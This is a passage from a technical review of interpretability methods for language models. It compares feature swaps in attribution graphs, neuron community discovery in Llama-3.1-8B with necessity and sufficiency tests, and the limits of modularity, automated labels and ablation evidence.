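| Pipeline's groups | 40 | 30.1 | 96.5 |
| Person's groups | 38 | 26.2 | 4.0 |
| 21 most influential | 3 | 6.1 | 21 |
| 100 most influential | 6 | 12.2 | 100 |
| 200 most influential | 1 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Person's features, names shuffled | 0 | 0.0 | 3.4 |

The pipeline did about as well as the person, but it amplified about 24 times as many features per attempt. The person's groups also usually worked at a lower strength, with a median of 2.0 compared with 4.1 for the pipeline's. Many of the pipeline's features may therefore contribute little, or the person may have picked more specific ones.

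The 100 most influential features are a useful control because they match the pipeline's average number of features and have about twice the total influence. Swapping them changed only six states. The gap is smaller per attempt, at 30.1 percent for the pipeline and 12.2 percent for the influential features, because both groupings with intact names had seven combinations to try, while the influential features were swapped as a single set.

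In an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo had used the pipeline's names to divide the influential features into combinations. The top 200 features then changed 82 percent of the states, the same as the pipeline. Without this grouping, the figure fell to 2 percent. The grouping helped either because the names picked out the right subsets or because they provided more attempts.

Shuffling the names helps to separate these explanations. The person's 22 features stayed the same and were still tested with seven combinations and the strength search, but they produced no hits. Extra attempts are therefore not enough if the names are wrong. This control tests the names more directly than random features do, but it covers only one target, and the shuffled sets had less than a third of the total influence per attempt.

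### Misses and stated limits

Some failed swaps suggest a better label for a group. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the researchers amplified only the group for the target's company, hoping to get the founder, Palmer Luckey. The model gave a probability of about 55 percent to "Rift", the name of the product, so the "company" features seem to represent the product. Similarly, a swap from Vermont to Kansas produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. "Kansas cities" might be a better label for the amplified features.

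Birardi and Paulo also considered counting a swap as partly successful if the target's logit ever rose above its normal value. Among the state swaps where both answers initially became less likely, this happened in 92 percent of labelled runs and 29 percent of random ones. For books, the figures were 92 and 89 percent. Because the measure barely separated labelled runs from random ones on books, they demoted it to a supporting measure.

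The researchers acknowledge that they did not use the same swaps to test other ways of clustering the features, so the results don't show that their rules group features better than an existing algorithm would. Most of the prompts also have no human standard, which makes it hard to tell whether a miss comes from the grouping, the attribution graph or the transcoder. Some misses may occur because the graphs hold attention fixed while the swaps let it change.

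All the swaps use one small model and English prompts that ask factual questions with one unstated step. On a French prompt about opposites, the English probes and word list produced no usable groups until Birardi added French ones. Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have identified the variables the model uses to compute its answers.

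## Neuron communities tested for necessity and sufficiency

Shilov and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, searched millions of ordinary passages of text for groups of neurons that are repeatedly influential together, and only afterwards asked what each group does. The studies of attribution graphs had instead started from questions that researchers chose, such as those about capitals, founders and sums. The method, called neuron community discovery, found thousands of communities in Llama-3.1-8B, which the team tested on new text for both necessity and sufficiency.

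### From ten million prompts to communities

Half of the ten million prompts come from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and a quarter each from English Wikipedia and FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The researchers added about 500,000 prompts for behaviours known to involve few neurons, including code, quiz answers and switches between languages.

From these prompts, the researchers build the co-occurrence graph described earlier, which links neurons that often rank in the top five of their layers on the same prompts. They take attribution scores from the last token only, and link two neurons only if the pair has at least five shared prompts and a high z-score. They leave out the last two of the 32 layers, where even one prediction seems to depend on many neurons. They then pool the Leiden communities from six resolutions, remove 17 "always-on" neurons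 (those in the top-five lists of more than 20 percent of prompts), and discard any community with more than 128 neurons.

An attribution score is an estimate, so the researchers checked it against neurons that others had found by a different method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of the same model. They first looked for directions in the residual stream that hold the model's answer, and confirmed that changing those directions changes the answer. They then picked the neurons that write most strongly to those directions. Zeroing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86 percent.

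Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 18 by their average attribution on 256 prompts of each kind. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for sums, 20 of the 26 for questions about hours, 13 of the 16 for months and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would include an average of 0.08 of the 28 sum neurons, so the score clearly identifies the right neurons. However, the graph uses only the top five neurons on a single prompt, a stricter cutoff than the top 40 averaged over many prompts, so it may still omit some neurons of this kind.

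### Three tests

Each test zeroes some neurons at the last token of a held-out prompt and measures the KL divergence between the original prediction and the new one. The tests apply to a community C within a set of layers S, chosen from the layers that contain its members:

- **Community necessity:** zero the members of C in S. The divergence must be at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** zero every MLP neuron in S except the members of C and the always-on neurons. The divergence must be at most 0.2.
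- **Layer necessity:** zero every MLP neuron in S except the always-on neurons. The divergence must be at least 0.7.

If the model was originally certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.7 means the word's probability fell to about 50 percent, and 0.2 means it fell to 82 percent.

Without layer necessity, a community could pass the sufficiency test trivially. If the neurons in S contribute nothing to a prediction, deleting all of them does no harm, so any community, even an empty one, appears sufficient.

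A community can pass both the necessity and sufficiency tests even when the neurons in S have no combined effect, because neurons can cancel each other. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 99 percent and "is" 1 percent. The community adds 6 to the logit of "are", and the other neurons in S subtract 6. Removing the community cuts "are" to about 20 percent, a divergence of 1.55, so it passes the necessity test. Keeping only the community raises "are" to nearly 100 percent, a divergence of 0.05, so it passes the sufficiency test too. But removing everything in S changes nothing, because the two effects cancel. Only the layer necessity test reveals that these layers made no net contribution for the community to preserve.

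Shilov and colleagues call a community active on a prompt if it passes all three tests with the same set of layers. They test each community on every consecutive run of entries in its list of layers, so a community spread over six layers has 21 chances to pass. They test it only on prompts whose lists include at least one of its members.

Sufficiency has a limited meaning here, because the neurons in all other layers and all the attention heads keep working normally. A community that passes this test can stand in for the MLP neurons of its own layers, but it may depend on a great deal of computation elsewhere.

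Arora and colleagues set a harder test on the same model. For agreement between subject and verb, they kept a circuit of neurons and replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons, in every layer, with their averages. They measured the result by

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, and "nothing" means that every neuron is ablated. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with every neuron ablated and 3.65 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is 3.15 / 3.5, or 0.9. The denominator does a similar job to layer necessity, since it is zero when the neurons make no difference.

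About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating those 200 did nearly as much damage as ablating all the neurons. But this circuit was built for one task chosen in advance, and the score is based only on the two verb forms, whereas the KL divergence in Shilov and colleagues' tests covers the whole vocabulary.

Arora and colleagues mainly used mean ablation, whereas the community tests use zero ablation. However, the comparison described earlier suggests that this choice matters little for Llama models.

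### "An" before a vowel

One of the communities seems to ensure that the word after the article "an" begins with a vowel sound. It is active on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7 percent of which end in the article "an".

That figure doesn't measure how often the community is inactive after "an". Shilov and colleagues therefore sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community was active on them. They focused on six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. These layers contain 86,016 neurons, four of which are always on.

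| Neurons zeroed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six members | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the always-on four | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six members and the always-on four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top word's probability averaged 0.57 before any ablation, so removing six neurons eliminates most of it. Keeping only those six and the four always-on neurons preserves most predictions almost exactly. The medians imply that at least half of the prompts pass each test, but the paper doesn't report the share that pass all three.

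Removing the six members does more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. One likely reason is that some of the other neurons promote words that would suit the sentence but start with a consonant. When the six are gone, nothing in those layers counteracts these other neurons.

In the paper's example, the model gives "essential" a probability of 75 percent after "Diagnostic services play an". With the six neurons ablated, the most likely next word is "crucial", at 33 percent. "Crucial" has a similar meaning but is ungrammatical after "an", which is the kind of error the label predicts. The ablation has little effect on a few prompts, such as "to give you an", where the familiar phrase is enough to predict "example".

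Removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged, but removing so few at random usually has little effect. The change from "essential" to "crucial" and the sufficiency result are therefore better evidence for the label.

A shorter label, such as "the *an* neurons", would be ambiguous. *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, an earlier blog post, describes a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting the word "an". The Llama community instead helps predict the word that follows "an".

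### How the six neurons share the work

To find out which members matter, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community was active. They zeroed everything in the six layers except the community's six members and the always-on neurons, then tried all 64 combinations of the members. The table gives the average KL divergence for some of these combinations, naming each neuron by its layer.

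| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| All except 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| Only 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Only 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, reducing the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Even so, removing it or any other single neuron from the community has almost no effect, because the remaining five make up for it. Removing the neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12 together does serious damage, but removing four neurons can do much less if the two that remain are those in layers 5 and 12.

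Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement redundant voting. The neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome, and several combinations of them are enough to produce it. A researcher who ablated the six one at a time would probably conclude that none of them mattered.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why this happens by treating the connections in a circuit as logic gates. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Single ablations reveal the inputs to AND and ADDER gates because removing any one of them changes the result, but removing one input from an OR gate changes little because another input is still present.

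An alternative method starts from a run on an altered prompt and restores the original activations one part at a time. Restoring any single input switches on an OR gate, so this method finds all of the gate's inputs. It misses the inputs of an AND gate instead, because restoring one does nothing while the others are missing.

Logic gates also show why necessity and sufficiency are worth testing together. If two neurons are interchangeable, a community with only one of them can pass the sufficiency test but will fail the necessity test, because the other neuron can still perform the same function. A community with both neurons can pass both tests. So when the "an" community passes both, an equally good backup is unlikely to exist outside it for those prompts.

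Chen and colleagues also argue that gradient-based estimates miss the inputs of OR gates. When either input is enough on its own, a small change to one has no effect, so both gradients are near zero. This could be a problem for community discovery, which relies on gradients. The method still found the six "an" neurons, perhaps because their contributions add up gradually instead of working as a strict OR gate. Ranking neurons may also help, since a neuron only has to score higher than others in its layer. The method could still miss a group of neurons that are near-perfect substitutes for each other.

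Other communities depend much more on a single member. One, with seven neurons in four layers between 23 and 27, copies a name from earlier in the text. Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of the name, a divergence of 7.37 would mean the name's probability fell below 0.1 percent. The copying community and the "an" community pass the same three tests, so passing them doesn't show whether a community's members can partly substitute for each other or whether it depends on one neuron.

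### Labels and wrong answers

The table gives more examples from the paper. In each case, the researchers removed the community's neurons and recorded the model's new top prediction. The percentages are probabilities.

| Label | Neurons | End of prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is* or *are* after "there" | 9 | "so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
| Plural *-s* | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | are (13%) | leaders (53%) |
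| Adverbial *-ly* | 8 | "two independent normally" | distributed (100%) | variables (99%) |
| Copying a name | 7 | "should check the" | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |
| Multiplication | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (100%) | 43 (51%) |
| "Each other" | 6 | "come together to help" | each (81%) | their (67%) |
| Suppressing "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

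Some of the model's wrong answers support the labels better than a large KL divergence alone could. "Leaders" would be a good continuation of "some NGO", so the model seems to have lost the *-s*. Likewise, "variables" would follow naturally from "two independent normal".

Each row is one prompt that the researchers chose as an illustration, though they say most of the communities they inspected had similarly consistent effects. They don't report testing the plural community on "children" or "bus", which would show whether it detects plural nouns, the ending *-s*, or only the two together.

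The community labeled "multiplication" also supports division and unit conversion, such as predicting "68mi" after "112km (", so "scaling one number by another" might be a better description. Shilov and colleagues also found an addition community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, next to or among the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified in layer 18.

### How many predictions the communities explain

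At least one community is active on 10.3 percent of nearly nine million held-out prompts, and the researchers count these prompts as explained. The explanation may be very partial, because the community only has to account for the MLP neurons' contribution in a single layer.

Fewer prompts meet stricter requirements, though the drop is sometimes small. A single community explains at least four layers on 8.7 percent of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3 percent. Communities limited to 16 neurons explain at least one layer on 6.7 percent of prompts.

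The best single resolution setting, 256, covers 5.7 percent of prompts, a little over half of what the six settings cover together. Some behaviours therefore appear only when the groups are larger or smaller. Adding eight more settings raises the total by less than 0.1 percentage points. Coverage is almost the same on the prompts used to build the communities as on held-out prompts (10.2 percent), so the communities are not specific to the texts in which they were found.

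But thousands of communities, each with many chances to pass, would explain some prompts by luck. Shilov and colleagues estimated how many in a separate experiment with communities built from one million prompts. They took every community that explained at least one prompt and shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. For example, the "an" community's neuron in layer 14 might swap with a layer-14 neuron from the "each other" community. The shuffle preserved each community's size and layers, and the number of communities each neuron belonged to.

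The first 10,000 real communities explained 9.94 percent of about 852,000 prompts, compared with 2.91 percent for the shuffled ones. Both figures come from the same prompts, whereas the paper's main text compares 10.3 percent from the larger experiment with a baseline of 3 percent.

This is a much stricter control than random neurons, because the shuffled groups consist of neurons that have already proved influential. If one neuron is responsible for most of a layer's contribution, any group that contains it may pass the tests in that layer. This is probably how most of the shuffled groups succeeded. The difference of about seven percentage points comes from having the right neurons together. The paper doesn't report a shuffled figure for communities that explain four or twelve layers at once, where shuffled groups should pass by chance much less often.

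The same experiment compared ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer:

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94 |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04 |
| Activation times gradient, for the word that actually came next | 8.88 |
| Gradient alone | 6.31 |
| Activation alone, three versions | 2.53 to 2.74 |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91 |

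Choosing neurons by activation alone did slightly worse than shuffling the communities found by attribution. This suggests that activation is a poor guide to which neurons jointly affect a prediction. Many of the component graphs described earlier also connect parts that are active together, but most of them use attention heads or learned features instead of neurons, so the result may not apply to them.

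### Labels made from ablation effects

Shilov and colleagues used a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, to label the 5,281 communities from resolution 256 that were active on at least ten held-out prompts, because there were too many to read by hand. They gave it each community's size, its layers and up to 100 of the prompts on which the community was active. Each example consisted of the last 200 characters of the prompt, the actual next word, and the studied model's top three predictions before and after the ablation.

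The labeller is instructed to focus on how the predictions change, not on the topic of the text. It must choose one main label from a fixed list of 23, which includes fixed phrases, long-range agreement, code syntax, factual recall and "unclear". It also writes a short name for the function.

Several rules separate labels that are easy to confuse. If ablating the community makes the model predict the same word on nearly every prompt, the community normally suppresses that word. If the model already predicts the same word before ablation, and the prompts have related triggers, the community promotes that word after those triggers. If the trigger is always the same but the next word varies, the community selects a suitable continuation.

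Suppose a community is active on ten prompts about mining, cooking and chemistry, and removing it makes "salt" the top prediction in all of them. A labeller who sees those predictions can tell that the community suppresses "salt", whereas one who sees only the prompts might call it a chemistry community. Patel and colleagues' labeller did not see the effects of removing a feature.

The researchers then combined the 23 labels into eight classes. The last column gives each class's share of the prompts that these communities explain.

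| Class | Example of what a community does | Share of communities (%) | Share of prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completes "made up" | 42.3 | 31.3 |
| Token suppression | Makes "fraction" less likely | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Formatting | Closes a parenthesis | 9.3 | 19.4 |
| Topic | Promotes words about abstract algebra | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Sub-word completion | Finishes a name split into pieces | 8.0 | 6.0 |
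| Retrieval and computation | Multiplies two numbers | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Grammar | Chooses "is" or "are" | 2.9 | 15.3 |
| Other | Has no consistent effect | 5.3 | 2.5 |

Most of these communities do small jobs, such as completing "each other" or making one word less likely. Grammar communities are rare, but each applies to many prompts. Only 3.7 percent of communities handle retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, copying and factual recall. These shares would probably differ with a different mixture of texts. Shilov and colleagues also note that the method finds frequent behaviours more easily.

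Some class names are too narrow. For example, "token suppression" includes communities that promote one word everywhere, even where it is wrong, and "common phrases" includes communities that choose between near-synonyms.

The instructions may also have affected the shares. The labeller was told that two of the labels had applied to about 5 and 1.5 percent of cases in a hand review of 1,378 communities, and that using either one for more than about 10 percent would be too often. It labelled one community at a time, so it couldn't check its own percentages, but being told that the two labels were rare may have led it to avoid them.

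The labels are based on the ablations, so those ablations can't independently test them. The same was true of Deng and colleagues' modules. Shilov and colleagues don't score their labels on new prompts. They warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and present the classes only to illustrate what the communities might do.

### Precision and recall

Finding out whether a label is too broad or too narrow requires both recall and precision. Shilov and colleagues use recall to mean how often the community is active on prompts that fit the label. The corresponding precision is how often the prompts on which the community is active fit the label.

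Oikarinen and colleagues use an example to show why both are needed. A neuron is active on pictures of pets. The test set has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

"Dog" is too narrow and has low precision because one of the three pictures that activate the neuron is a cat. "Animal" is too broad and has low recall because half of the animals don't activate the neuron. Only "pet" scores 1 on both precision and recall.

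(Oikarinen and colleagues use the two words the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. Huang and colleagues do the same.)

The labeller in the community study sees only prompts on which the community is active. These prompts can show that "dog" is too narrow, because one of them doesn't fit it, but they can't show that "animal" is too broad. That would take a prompt that fits the label but leaves the community inactive, such as the one about the bear. Anyone who checks the label against the list of active prompts has the same problem, and adding more active prompts wouldn't help, since a label that is too broad fits all of them.

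For "an before a vowel", the researchers have evidence of both precision and recall. The share of active prompts that end in the article "an", 99.7 percent, measures precision. The 8,000 prompts chosen without regard to the community are a check on recall, and the six neurons have the expected effects on most of them. These prompts were easy to collect because a program can find every text that contains "an".

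Most labels have no such check. Suppose a community is active on 40 prompts about football and the labeller calls it "football vocabulary". The community might be inactive on thousands of other football prompts and relevant only to the names of leagues. To measure its recall, someone would have to decide what counts as football vocabulary and collect a varied set of prompts that call for it. Shilov and colleagues say that many behaviours have unclear boundaries and need inspection by hand, which is hard to do for thousands of communities.

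A correct label could also have low recall. A community whose removal causes a divergence of 0.6 affects the prediction but fails the necessity test, so it counts as inactive. The tests also apply only at the last token, so they would miss neurons that act earlier in the prompt. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 before the model reaches the equals sign.

The study already has some of the material for a larger check. In a separate request, the language model summarizes each community in one sentence, describes what happens when the community is removed, and describes a typical prompt in enough detail to produce more like it. Researchers could use the summaries to write new prompts that vary in wording and subject, then run the three tests on them. For the football community, they could include prompts about players, rules and scores as well as leagues.

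## When a label describes a functional circuit

None of these studies has shown, step by step, how the members of a module found by a clustering algorithm compute something together. The last column of the table gives the hardest question on which each study has evidence. The four possible questions, raised earlier about "plural nouns", are whether the members belong together (grouping), whether changing them changes the model's behaviour (effect), whether that change is the one the label predicts (label), and whether the members carry out the steps the label describes (mechanism).

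| Study | What joins two parts | Source of the label | Control | Intervention | Hardest question with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hod and colleagues | Weights or correlated activations | None | Random groups, same layer and size | Zero ablation | Effect |
| Wang | Weights | Known heads in the community | Random heads, same layers | Mean ablation | Label, for one task |
| Xu | Attention that sharpens on the same inputs | Known classes of head | Random heads, same number | Zero ablation | Effect |
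| Kendiukhov | Co-activation | Gene databases | Overlap expected by chance | None on modules | Grouping |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Shared skill profiles | Skills listed by GPT-3.5 | Random matrices of the same type | Fine-tuning | Grouping |
| Li and colleagues | Activity in the same blocks of text | Document types | Shuffled clusters | None | Grouping |
| Yu and colleagues | Activity on the same texts | Language model, from texts | K-means clusters | None | Grouping |
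| Deng and colleagues | Correlated activations on one prompt | Words in the prompt, checked by ablation | Other tasks | Ablation, steering | Label, mainly for countries |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Attribution | People | Other groups in the graph | Negative steering, substitution | Mechanism, in part |
| Patel and colleagues | Similar descriptions | GPT-5 mini | Random groups, for detection only | Zeroing, doubling | Effect, without a control |
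| Arora and colleagues (*ADAG*) | Similar attribution profiles | Language models, from the profiles | Other clusters | Zeroing, doubling | Label, with mixed results |
| Birardi and Paulo | Same role and name | Rules applied to probe prompts | Random features; equally influential features | Swaps | Label, except for paintings |
| Shilov and colleagues | High attribution on the same prompts | Language model, from ablations | Random neurons; shuffled communities | Zero ablation | Label, for "an" and a few others |

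Most studies that went no further than grouping put components together if they were active on the same inputs. Those that also labelled their groups mostly used the model's output to form the groups or choose among them. The controls vary widely in strictness, and only Birardi and Paulo built one that matched the labelled groups' influence on the answer.

### One partition among many

A label depends on where the algorithm drew the group's boundary, and an algorithm can draw boundaries in a graph that has no groups. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral give an example in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* with 200 nodes, where each pair has a 2 percent chance of a link, which makes about 400 links. Seven equal groups chosen at random would contain about 8 links each. But there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that at least one division typically has about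 36 links in each group. That division has a modularity of 7 × 36/400 − 1/7, or about 0.49, even though the links were placed at random.

For a random graph with n nodes and m links, their estimate of the highest modularity comes to

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√n) (n/m)^(2/3).

Wang's graph of GPT-2 small has 133 connected heads and 717 links, so the formula gives a Q of about 0.27. The actual partition scored 0.283, and the ten seeds ranged from 0.264 to 0.285. The comparison is rough because the formula leaves out link weights and assumes all nodes have about the same number of links, but the score seems close to what a random graph of the same density would get. Q therefore adds little evidence for the induction community, which is supported mainly by the known heads inside it and by the ablations.

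A different problem arises in graphs with real modules, where many partitions score almost equally well. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) consider k equally large modules with few links between them. Merging two of them lowers modularity (Q) by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 modules. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways to combine the modules, or more than 500,000 when k is 20.

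Merging groups sometimes even raises the score. Good and colleagues describe a ring of 24 cliques, each made up of five nodes that all link to each other, with one link between neighbouring cliques. Each clique has a total degree of 22 and the graph has 264 links, so the number of links expected by chance between two cliques is 22²/528, or 0.92, which is less than the one link between neighbours. Merging neighbouring cliques in pairs therefore raises Q from 0.8674 to 0.8712, even though it hides the obvious groups.

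Good and colleagues found that nearly all of the disagreement between high-scoring partitions of the metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum* was about the largest modules, which a researcher would probably label first. When they kept the nine largest modules of each partition and merged the rest into one group, the average distance between partitions fell by only 0.05 percent.

Changing the resolution setting doesn't remove the difficulty. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that modularity tends both to merge small clusters and to split large ones, and that avoiding both at once seems basically impossible. Shilov and colleagues use a different score, the Constant Potts Model, but Good and colleagues expect near-ties with other scores too.

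Shilov and colleagues pool candidate communities from six settings and keep those that pass their interventions, so it doesn't matter much whether any one partition was the best. I think this works for testing whether a group has an effect, but it doesn't establish which neurons belong to the group. Adding an idle neuron to the "an" community would change none of the three test results. To determine membership, researchers need to test the neurons separately and in combination.

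### Known categories as an answer key

Researchers can also choose between partitions by preferring the one that matches categories people already know. Xu chose the number of clusters this way, and Bhandari and colleagues compared their skill communities with four human mental functions. In *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue against treating such categories as the right answer. When clusters and categories disagree, the algorithm may have failed, but the categories may also be irrelevant to the links, the clusters and categories may capture different aspects of the graph, or the graph may have no communities.

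Peel and colleagues' main example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often judge algorithms by whether they recover the factions, but under one standard statistical model, a division into leaders and followers describes the friendships better. If the anthropologist who studied the club had recorded only who its officers were, the leader-follower division might have become the accepted answer. Peel and colleagues also prove that researchers can't determine from a network alone which groups produced it, because different groupings and different processes can generate the same links.

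This kind of mismatch is common. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the groups found by popular algorithms with the known groups in a collection of datasets and found a poor match for all of them. Bhandari and colleagues' communities could therefore be meaningful even though they failed to match the human functions. And even if Xu's clusters had matched well, other clusters could also have been sensible.

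Peel and colleagues suggest a more modest test of whether the categories are related to the links. It measures how well the categories describe the graph, then repeats the measurement many times with the categories shuffled among the nodes. In the friendship network of a law firm, four of the five recorded attributes passed at the 0.05 level. Several labels can therefore be related to the same graph, and passing doesn't make any of them the best description. For attention heads, the equivalent would be to shuffle the known classes among the heads and keep the graph fixed.

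### Errors in the words

Even if a module's boundary is right, its label may be wrong, and a good score for the label may not reveal the error. Huang and colleagues checked 300 of GPT-4's best-scoring explanations of neurons, using two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence, and the researchers tested whether the neuron became active. For the second, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the explanation. They also checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent of them valid.

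They combined the two error rates into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The explanations averaged 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons scored zero. But the correlation between F1 and GPT-4's own score was −0.1, so among these 300 neurons a higher score from GPT-4 did not indicate a more accurate explanation.

The result for groups of neurons is more worrying for anyone who labels modules. Huang and colleagues took several neurons with similar explanations, trained a simple classifier on their activations, and tested whether it could detect when the concept was present. They compared it with a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons from a layer.

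| Neurons used | Similar explanations: F1 | Random neurons: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the explanations hardly helped. A classifier can find traces of many concepts in almost any 16 neurons, so its success is weak evidence that those neurons form a module for the concept. Yu and colleagues also trained a classifier to test their modules, so their test has the same weakness.

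Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanation suggests. For example, an experimenter might run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give a neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. This method is called an interchange intervention. Unlike ablation, it uses an activation from a real input and tests for a particular new answer.

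Researchers tested groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming capitals. In each layer, they swapped the neurons whose explanations scored highest for the concept. For every concept except numbers, this changed the answers about as often as swapping random neurons did. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent chosen this way accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The layer therefore did contain neurons that mattered to the task, but the explanations were a poor guide to finding them.

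One reply to this study is that it tested explanations written only from activating texts, for single neurons in GPT-2 XL, whereas later methods also use outputs or select neurons by attribution. Shilov and colleagues cite *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which short descriptions predict the strong activations of neurons in a much newer model. That answers part of the objection, though strong activations are the easiest to describe. Shilov and colleagues still cite Huang and colleagues when they warn that their own labels may be wrong.

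Part of the trouble is that natural language can be vague. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 explanations contain the words "related to", and it is unclear whether a label such as "pizza and related food items" covers pasta or mozzarella. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. It would suit a rule like "an before a vowel" more than a topic like "football vocabulary".

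### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues' results raise a different objection, because they found that random transformers often get description scores as high as trained ones. In many settings, autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. Different words enter a network as different vectors, and random weights don't erase those differences, so a feature can follow a single word even if the transformer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues don't call the scores useless, but they recommend routinely comparing against random transformers and measuring how abstract a feature is, since a feature for "dog" should need less learning than one for sarcasm.

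Birardi and Paulo present their random controls as an answer to this critique, because the control features are meant to differ from the labelled ones only in the concept. Their swaps have a further advantage because a network with random weights contains no information about state capitals. A feature in such a network might get a perfect description score for "Texas", but amplifying it could not reliably change the output from "Indianapolis" to "Austin".

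### What ablation can hide and what it can invent

The best-known difficulty with intervention is that other parts of the network can compensate when an experimenter removes a module. The module's measured effect then depends on what else the experimenter removes.

Comparing the sum of the separate losses with the joint loss takes little compute and can show how two parts are arranged. The separate losses add up to 200 percent if a behaviour needs both parts, as in Chen and colleagues' AND gate, and to zero if either part is enough, as in their OR gate.

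In Wang's induction community, the loss from removing the five induction heads and the loss from removing the other 25 members add up to 133.7 percent, but removing all 30 together causes a loss of only 94.7 percent. This would be expected if some of the 25 feed the induction heads. Within the 25, the separate losses add up to far less than the loss from removing them all together, which suggests that some members act as backups for others.

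These figures don't show whether the backups were already active or became active only after the ablation. An experimenter could check by recording the backups' outputs with and without the ablation. They could also hold later components at their original values so that those components can't react. Friedman and Song do something like this when they steer features. They add each feature's changed contribution to the original MLP outputs over a window of layers, and they vary where the window ends. If ablating a module has a large effect when later layers are held fixed and a small one when they are free to change, the later layers are compensating for the ablation.

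Ablation can also have an effect that is weak evidence of what the module does. Wang replaced each part's output with its mean instead of zero, because later layers have adapted to the average output, and calculated the means on the same kind of text as each test. Even so, GPT-Neo was too fragile to test, because almost any module will look necessary when random damage is so harmful. A single dimension holds 43 percent of the variance in its residual stream, and deleting two random directions from the stream destroyed between 60 and 98 percent of the copying, compared with 0.2 percent in GPT-2 small.

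General damage makes a module look more important than it is in a necessity test, but less sufficient than it is in a sufficiency test, where the experimenter removes nearly everything except the module. The "an" community kept most predictions intact after about 86,000 other neurons were removed, so damage can't easily explain its sufficiency result. A community that fails such a test might still be sufficient if the other neurons were set to less disruptive values than zero.

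### From an effect to a mechanism

Claiming a mechanism requires stating its steps, and causal abstraction is a framework for doing this. The researcher writes a small causal model, such as city → state → capital, and states which parts of the network correspond to each variable. The causal model predicts the effect of changing a variable, and the researcher tests that prediction with interchange interventions on the corresponding parts of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the network gives the predicted answer.

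A well-chosen pair of prompts can distinguish explanations that ordinary swaps can't. Suppose a module in a graph for "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" has the label "California". It might represent the state or the answer, "Sacramento". Copying its activations into another question about a capital gives "Sacramento" either way. Copying them into "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is" can separate the two explanations. If the module represents the state, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles. If it represents the capital, the model should output "Sacramento", which is not the largest city in either state. Deng and colleagues' experiments with countries come close to this test because they changed the country and the relation separately.

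Birardi and Paulo place their swaps on a scale of three levels of claim from Geiger and colleagues' *Causal abstraction* (2025). Telling the levels apart requires intervention. They claim the first two levels for their groups, but not the third, which is full identification of the hidden variables in the mechanism. Their hit rates should not be taken as establishing that third level.

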